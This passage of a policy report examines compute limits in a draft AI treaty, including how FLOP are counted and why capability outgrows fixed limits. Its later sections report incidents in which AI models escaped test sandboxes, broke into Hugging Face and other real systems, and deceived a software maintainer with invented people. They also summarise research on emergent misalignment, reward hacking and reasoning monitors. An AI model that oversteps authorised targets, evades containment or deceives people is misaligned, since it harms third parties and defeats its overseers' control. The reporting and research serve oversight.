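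An outsider may have trouble telling these cases apart. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies estimate how much compute each customer uses, and treats the total as an upper bound on any single run. A cloud company would see that the team used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, but would need more information to know whether this was one large run or five small ones.

The boundary between runs is also uncertain when a team modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the team normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty limits further training of such a model to 10²³ FLOP, whatever its original size.

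Under the one-third rule, a team's limit depends on how much compute another developer used to train the original model. If the team cannot find out or estimate that figure, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. A team that used 10²³ FLOP to modify a model like DeepSeek-R1 would be far below the limit if it knew the original figure, but at about three times the limit if it did not.

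### One plan, two totals

The table applies two counting methods to variations on the original 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP plan. One is the method the EU uses for its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and the other follows a literal reading of the draft treaty. The EU has no threshold at 10²² FLOP, but its method works at any scale.

| Variation | Total under the European Commission's method | Total under the draft treaty |
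|---|---|---|
| Recalculating all intermediate results | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1.02 × 10²² |
| Using 2 billion tokens of unpublished synthetic text, selected from 20 billion | 1.05 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10²¹, since writing text changes no parameters |
| Training in 32-bit | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²², if operations are weighted by bits |
| Adding 25 percent more data and reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10²² | 1.06 × 10²², or two runs below 10²² |
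| Repeating the run with five seeds | 7.7 × 10²¹ each | 7.7 × 10²¹ each, or 3.8 × 10²² |
| Averaging the five resulting models | 3.8 × 10²² | Not specified |

Neither counting method is stricter in every case. A team used to the European rules could break the treaty by using memory-saving techniques. In Europe, a team used to the treaty could undercount its compute by leaving out what it used to generate synthetic text.

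The underlying disagreement is about the purpose of the count. The Frontier Model Forum wants it to track capability, so it excludes recalculation and discarded versions of a model, which don't improve the final product. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises these exclusions. It counts all the compute a project uses, including recalculation and abandoned branches, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

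The broader count is harder to manipulate, because a developer cannot shrink it by relabelling part of the work as discarded. However, it is less closely related to what the final model can do, and it would penalise a careful team for repeating its experiments. The exception for reducing risk could help safety researchers, but it is unclear how it would apply to an experiment that trains a capable new model in order to study it.

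The European Commission takes a position between these. It excludes compute used for failed experiments that only inform the researchers, for testing the model, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning. But it includes compute used to generate discarded synthetic text if the developer had to generate that text to find the text it kept. Erben and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which includes all compute that directly updates the parameters unless a specific exclusion applies. They warn that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

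### How likely is an honest mistake?

A large error in basic arithmetic is unlikely, because the team can estimate its compute in advance and has to pay for the chips. But, as MIRI concedes, there are still technical ambiguities in how to count FLOP, which cause the largest discrepancies in the example. Omitting minor operations changes the total by a few percent, while recalculation changes it by a third, the number format by a factor of two, and the treatment of repeated runs by a factor of five.

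Moderate changes also add up. If a team trains on 25 percent more data, adds post-training worth 20 percent of the new total and then learns that recalculation counts, its original figure roughly doubles:

1.25 × 1.2 × 1.33 ≈ 2

A run planned at half the limit could reach it in this way, even if no single mistake looks serious. To avoid this, the team would have needed one person to keep a running total of compute for the whole project under the right rules. Such tracking may be less common than it sounds, since CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that compute is not measured consistently across the industry, or in some cases between the divisions of one large company.

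A safety team's most likely accident is failing to report a run that exceeds the draft treaty's notification threshold of 10²² FLOP. The largest runs in the poisoning and filtering studies were only two or three times that threshold, but more than thirty times smaller than the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would not have checked a run that passes the notification threshold by mistake, whereas a run approaching the prohibition threshold would already have gone through the treaty's approval process, where they could question the compute estimate and correct a misunderstanding about the rules.

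Such mistakes would also be hard to detect from outside. *FLOP around and find out* points out that existing thresholds rely entirely on developers' own reports. A developer that miscounts in good faith will report the wrong number or not report at all, and the public would learn of the overshoot only if someone recalculated the total.

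## Why can a run within the limit still produce a dangerous model?

A team can count every operation correctly, stay below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and still produce a model far more capable than the people who set the limit expected, because compute is only one influence on a model's abilities. Better methods and data produce a more capable model from the same compute, and a short second stage of training can make a strong model much more capable. Researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities a run will produce, and a finished model can do more when its users give it more time or better tools.

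### The same compute buys more each year

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Much of the reduction probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but either way, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time. The post gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that took about as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

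Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. The most cited estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that this compute fell about threefold a year for language models from 2012 to 2023. The study considered only pre-training. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that a model's score, S, depends on its training compute, F, and on the quality of its methods and data, b:

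S = k × ln F + b

Here k shows how much the score rises with extra compute. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family share the same methods and data. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of:

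e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Aaron Scher of MIRI, the draft treaty's first author, got higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He found the least training compute used to reach each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

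Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reach a capability with little compute after somebody has reached it with a lot. His figures include gains from post-training. They also include distilled models, because learning from a stronger model is one way developers catch up. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate.

He checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it using about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, roughly a tenth as much. The newer model would have been below the draft treaty's limit, which the older, weaker model would have far exceeded.

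Critics of the post pointed out that its results for single capability levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on benchmarks. Scher does not rely on the headline number either, and his overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. One of the critics still expected a 13-fold fall over the following year on the same index. The Epoch AI post gives a guess of 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50. The evidence is poor, but most of it points to a severalfold fall each year.

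Small differences in the yearly rate have large effects on a fixed limit. The table shows these effects on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over two years | Earlier run that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would then match | Limit needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
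| 16-fold | 256-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, a run within the limit would match an earlier run that used more than twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1. At the 16-fold rate, the limit would have to fall below 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty's monitoring begins, to hold capability steady. But the 16-fold rate is a catch-up rate, which describes how fast developers reach capabilities that a larger model already has, so it would apply only if somebody had trained that larger model in the meantime.

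MIRI imagined its treaty taking effect one to two years after the proposal, so much of this progress could happen before the limit even applied. The draft treaty would then restrict research on better training methods. If those restrictions failed, regulators would have to lower the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

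### Does this progress reach small runs?

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce the gain in small experiments.

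First they took a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components had each saved less than half the compute, and together they had improved efficiency less than tenfold. The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one that took more training.

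The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the larger models of 2023, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that all the improvements since 2012 made small runs less than 100 times more efficient.

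If they are right, much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent progress would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. A treaty that capped compute would then also slow the efficiency gains that could make the cap ineffective.

However, this is limited reassurance for a safety team working at 10²² FLOP, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the treaty's notification threshold. The researchers also did not run their own tests of improvements in data or post-training. Distillation in particular can help a small model a great deal, as DistilBERT showed. Ho and colleagues suspect that efficiency may improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check.

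### Post-training a model that is already strong

Post-training can greatly improve a model because pre-training often leaves it with abilities it rarely uses. For example, a model may have trained on thousands of worked solutions to mathematics problems and still answer with a quick guess. Reinforcement learning can train it to work through the steps before answering. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes post-training as one reason models with similar training compute differ widely in performance.

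Epoch AI lists two estimates of the gain from post-training. Davidson and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a single technique usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Ho and Berg later estimated a gain of about tenfold for early reasoning models on GPQA and MATH, which test difficult science and mathematics. Multiplying these gains by Scher's yearly rates would count some of them twice, because his figures already include post-training.

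If post-training made up about 20 percent of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, as Erben and colleagues estimated, it took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If R1 gained as much as other early reasoning models, this stage improved its performance on science and mathematics by an amount that would otherwise have taken about ten times the compute. This comparison is rough because the tenfold estimate is not specific to R1. Companies also publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure the trend reliably.

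The starting model matters a great deal. According to the Epoch AI post, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, but became very important for models like GPT-4 and GPT-5. A safety team that post-trains its own small model is therefore in a different position from one that downloads a strong model and continues its training.

Strong starting models are easy to find. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall the released copies, which is why the draft treaty sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. That limit would prevent a team from repeating R1's post-training, which took about eight times as much compute, but not from getting a similar effect with a method that uses less compute.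 A team would not have to report further training below 10²² FLOP, even for a model the size of R1.

### What a loss forecast leaves out

A team might hope to predict a model's abilities before training it. Scaling laws let the team predict the loss. The usual form is:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the equation to smaller runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could become much better at writing computer exploits while its loss changed only slightly.

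*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly once model size or compute passes a certain point. The survey also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who objected in 2023 that these jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. If its accuracy on each step rises from 60 percent to 80 percent to 95 percent, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.6 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent. A test that counts only completed tasks shows almost no ability at first and then a sudden jump, even though the model's accuracy on each step improved gradually.

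This is a good objection to the idea that abilities appear from nowhere, but it is still unsafe to ignore sudden jumps in ability. An attacker breaking into a network needs every step to work, so the sudden rise in finished tasks is the change that matters. A team could have predicted that rise only if it had known which underlying skill to measure and how many steps the real task required.

Model performance is harder to forecast in practice than in controlled experiments. According to *Prescriptive Scaling*, accuracy often follows a simple law in such experiments, but noisy measurements and differences in training methods frequently break the pattern elsewhere. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier study in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably with scale. Better scoring methods remove only some of the irregularity. *Neural Neural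 Scaling Laws* (2026) also concludes that performance on particular tasks remains difficult to predict.

A model's abilities can fall short of forecasts as well as exceed them. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) found that falling loss did not bring equal improvement in every field, and suggests that some abilities may never appear in certain designs, however large the model. Overall capability is easier to forecast than any particular ability. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in a single score of overall capability, as it stood in September 2024, would have only slightly underestimated the best models of the following year, even though reasoning models arrived in between. But predictions based on the same score were too low for some of Anthropic's Claude models on a programming benchmark.

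Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their size and design differ. A team that reuses a familiar dataset could therefore forecast its model's capabilities by testing an existing model that was trained on the same data and has the loss the team expects to reach. But many safety experiments change the dataset on purpose, so they can't rely on this comparison. For example, O'Brien and colleagues removed biology, and Tice and colleagues added stories about AI. Those changes were unlikely to make a model more dangerous by accident, but a team that added a large amount of new technical material could not assume the same.

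Even forecasting loss takes more work than many teams put in. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, trying different combinations of training settings at each size. With only four combinations per size, no law was visible. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate law, and small errors still grew when they extrapolated to larger models.

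### More computation and better tools after training

The simplest way to improve a finished model's performance is to let it write out more reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such methods as a way to make progress without more training compute. On the index that Scher used, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with extended reasoning and 41 without it.

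Users can also let a model try many times. If a model has a 5 percent chance of writing a working exploit and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This works best when users can easily recognise success, as they can with an exploit that either opens the system or does not. It helps much less with a biological weapon, where each test would require laboratory work.

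None of this counts as training under the draft treaty, and it uses very little compute anyway. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a six-millionth of the notification threshold. Scher cites a study in which AI systems developed cyber exploits for about $24 per success. He concludes that whether a model can do a task at all usually matters more than how long it takes.

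Barnett sees inference scaling, the use of extra computation when running a model, as one way a limit on training could lose its effect. He also sees a possible safeguard, because a model that needs a great deal of this computation to become dangerous may require a large group of chips that inspectors already watch. But a model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few, so the safeguard would protect only against the uses that need the most computation.

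Tools can also supply what a model lacks, such as the dangerous biology that O'Brien and colleagues kept out of their models' training data. A team that tests a model without a search engine or a programming environment may therefore underestimate what it can do once someone connects them.

### When a safety method makes models more capable

A safety experiment can also increase danger without producing a dangerous model, if it leads to a method that makes other people's models more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

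Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, partly as safety research. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This preference does not show that the smaller model had new abilities, but RLHF made language models much more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

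The data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues studied as a safeguard may be a more recent case, although the evidence is indirect. The Epoch AI post lists filtering among the improvements in data quality that may explain much of the recent progress in efficiency. A developer could also use a classifier built to remove biology papers to collect more of them. Nobody has shown that a safety filter made a model more capable, so any harm is hypothetical for now.

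Better small-scale experiments would also help both safety researchers and companies that want more capable models. Safety researchers would need fewer large runs if they could get reliable answers from models with a few million parameters. Lourie and colleagues used their procedure to compare two arrangements of a transformer's layers and found which one works better in larger models. Companies could use the same procedure to make their models more capable.

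A compute limit does little to prevent spillover, because a method can be discovered in a very small experiment. But a method discovered this way may not work in a large run. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Someone usually has to test an idea in a large run to find out whether it works at that scale, and a treaty could restrict that run.

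### How much of this applies to small safety experiments?

Scher and colleagues observe that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, but warn that new methods could change this. The published safety studies support this observation. Even the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained got fewer than half of the harder biology questions right. Its training run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

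A run of 3 × 10²² FLOP would match the original R1 after about four and a half years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, or a little under two years at 16-fold. It could take longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that smaller runs benefit less from this progress. A surprising ability is also less likely at this scale, because developers have already trained and tested many models with similar amounts of compute. For a team that pre-trains a modest model from scratch on ordinary data, the risk of accidentally creating something dangerous seems low.

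Small experiments on strong models deserve more concern. A fine-tuning run of 10²⁰ FLOP looks trivial in a compute log, but if it starts from a model like R1, the result may keep most of R1's abilities and gain new ones. Distillation from a strong teacher raises a similar problem. In both cases, inspectors would learn more from knowing which strong model was used than from the size of the new run. Tools can also improve a model's abilities at any scale, although extra reasoning probably adds little to a very weak model.

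The harmless results of small safety runs are very little evidence that experiments near or above the prohibition threshold would also be harmless. Repeating the poisoning study with 130 billion parameters would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of sixfold annual progress, a team that used the newest methods and data for this experiment could produce a model as capable as an earlier one trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than 2,000 times the compute of the largest safety runs described above.

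## What has happened when safety work used dangerous capabilities on purpose?

Some safety work deliberately makes a model more dangerous. A developer that plans to release a model may first train a copy to be as harmful as possible, to learn what an attacker could do with it. Researchers also train faults such as dishonesty into models to study the faults and test remedies, much as medical researchers give laboratory animals a disease.

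These experiments deal with dangerous capabilities, which are harmful things a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and dangerous tendencies, which are harmful things it is inclined to do, such as deceiving its users. A model can have either without the other. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its tendencies but leaves most of its capabilities in place, so anyone measuring those capabilities has to get past the refusals. They usually turn off the filters around the model as well.

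### Training gpt-oss to do its worst

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, knowing that anyone could fine-tune it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried, before the release, to do what a capable attacker would do. The imagined attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars of chip time, and could improve an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

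The team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused. This training did not damage its general abilities. They also trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden code.

They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared the results with those of three open-weight models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1.

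The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. It was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Part of the improvement came from removing refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline.

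Training hardly improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on the puzzles, and no model got through the larger practice networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own computer, but would probably attract attention by doing so on someone else's.

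OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, and it kept the fine-tuned versions private.

This is a reasonable way to inform a release decision, although OpenAI was judging its own product. The training data was fairly small and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so a determined attacker might do better. The comparison with other open-weight models could also mislead because, as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of releases could reach High capability even if each was only slightly better than the last.

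The imagined million-dollar budget could also exceed a compute limit. At the price O'Brien and colleagues paid for their pre-training, it would buy about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the draft treaty's ceiling for further training of an existing model. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, so the real figure may be lower. Even so, a company complying with the treaty might need an exemption to find out what an attacker could do by exceeding the limit.

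### Training faults into models

Researchers have trained many kinds of faults into models, including backdoors, deliberate underperformance on capability tests, and tampering with the reward signal, all of which *AuditBench* (2026) lists. One of the best-studied faults was discovered unexpectedly. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers containing security flaws that nothing in the text pointed out. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

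Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same fault by training models on wrong advice. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples per field. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not develop the fault.

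The team then trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. They gave it no bad answers to copy, only higher scores when its advice was wrong. It still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This suggests that a mistake in the reward could cause misalignment even if nobody puts harmful text in the training data.

Producing the misalignment on purpose let the researchers look for its cause. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The pattern was sometimes detectable before the models gave misaligned answers. The misalignment was also easy to undo, since training on 200 good examples removed it from the model trained on insecure code.

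These experiments need very little compute. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. If each example averages 500 tokens, one pass through the data takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the draft treaty's notification threshold. When they adjusted all the parameters, which took eight H100s, 0.3 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. The rate was 3.4 percent when they trained only a small set of added parameters, which took a single smaller chip. They give a rate of roughly 20 percent for the original GPT-4o experiment.

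The misalignment rate also depended on model size. With the fewest added parameters, it reached 10 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model, but with the same data it stayed at about 2 percent or lower in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. A team that used only the smaller models would have found almost no misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt studied one family of models and ran some experiments only once, but their result clearly did not carry over from one model size to another.

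Other researchers have studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by making a program pass its tests without doing the job. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The 2025 study found that models which learned to cheat in the company's real training environments also misbehaved more widely, including in realistic tasks where they acted on their own. More varied safety training reduced the problem, as did "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model does not learn it as a general habit.

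Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect. After their model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The difference from Anthropic's result is hard to explain because, as Eshuijs and colleagues point out, Anthropic's study used private models and gave limited details of their training.

Eshuijs and colleagues instead trained eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 600 examples per run. Half of the simulated users rewarded answers that told them what they wanted to hear, such as encouragement to take up smoking. Larger models exploited these users less in the role of a therapist but more in the role of a general assistant. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would exploit users.

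All of these faults are artificial, so a remedy that works on them may not work on a fault that arises on its own. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that what researchers find inside a deliberately faulty model depends strongly and unpredictably on how they trained it. The experiments have been fairly safe, because giving a model a bad tendency does not give it new abilities. A version of GPT-4o that recommends bank robbery can do little more than the original. The same fault would matter more in the models that companies and governments were testing by the summer of 2026.

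### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) says it reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that block hacking in its products to measure the most the models could do. The models had permission to attack the software in each task. They worked on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but could install software through an internal service.

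The models escaped through previously unknown flaws in that service. They reached the internet, shared findings through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also used four accounts on other services and gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

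Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring flagged it. The break-in did not improve the models' scores. Most of them already had the hidden codes, and OpenAI's version of the test checked for nothing else. But the models had read a public description of the scoring and concluded that a code alone would not be enough.

The agent was extraordinarily capable, but it was acting on an ordinary tendency to try to finish its task. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another.

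The behaviour had started during training. In May and June OpenAI began reinforcement-learning runs for several new research models, including the one that later led the attack. On 12 May a model left a message for others, and on 26 May one reached the internet without permission. One of these runs rewarded complex cheating, which became more common. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how far it went. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

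OpenAI already had safeguards that might have helped. When its models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

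Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of what happened in training still depends mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

OpenAI has since deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. The company now isolates risky work more strictly and monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning and is training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

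### Anthropic finds three more cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. In six of them, its Claude models had broken into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. The earliest was in April.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran with an outside company, Irregular. The models had permission to attack fictional targets. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had the usual safety training, but Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring that it applies to released models.

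Three models were involved, and they reacted differently when they found signs that a target was real:

| Model | Harm | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Considered that the internet might be real, then reasoned that it was a simulation |
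| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That is fair for much of what happened, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing after it recognised a real company. Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 went too far, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

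Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has promised to monitor tests continuously and to check its contractors' systems more rigorously. It thinks that telling the models which systems they may attack could have prevented some of the harm.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

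In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet, because a human attacker could use it, and had the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what followed as unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The first such action was on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

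AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

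Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone or told it not to. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible without breaking the rules. The error cannot fully explain the model's behaviour, because it also broke the rules in runs where it had what it needed to succeed. AISI is still unsure when the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

A security alert about unusual traffic revealed the activity on 28 July, and AISI shut down every run within an hour. It now plans to restrict internet access in these exercises, monitor them live, and check that each task has a legitimate solution. A second testing organisation reported similar cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

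Models went wrong in about 8 percent of AISI's runs, but in only about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. Much of the gap is probably due to the test conditions. AISI gave its models open internet access and a hard exercise, while Anthropic's figure covers a huge range of tests in which a model might have got online. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk in other experiments.

### From tests to training runs

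In all of these incidents, people were testing how dangerous a model was, which gave them a reason to remove safeguards but did nothing to contain the model. A compute limit would not have helped either, because the models had already been trained.

These cases are only indirect evidence about large safety training runs. A model has no tools during ordinary pre-training, so it cannot break into anything while it trains, however large the run is. The poisoning and filtering studies mostly used this kind of training. Reinforcement learning is riskier when the model can run programs or use a network, and OpenAI's runs in May and June are the best evidence for that. But OpenAI meant those runs to produce new research models and has not described them as safety experiments. No case here involved a model that caused harm during a large training run declared as safety research.

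A team that trains a large model for a safety experiment will usually have to test what it can do afterwards, and may have to remove its refusals to measure its capabilities accurately. To run such tests safely, the team in the opening example would have needed a test environment secure enough to contain a model skilled at hacking, before it knew that its model had that skill.

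## How can monitoring tell a safety experiment from a prohibited training run?

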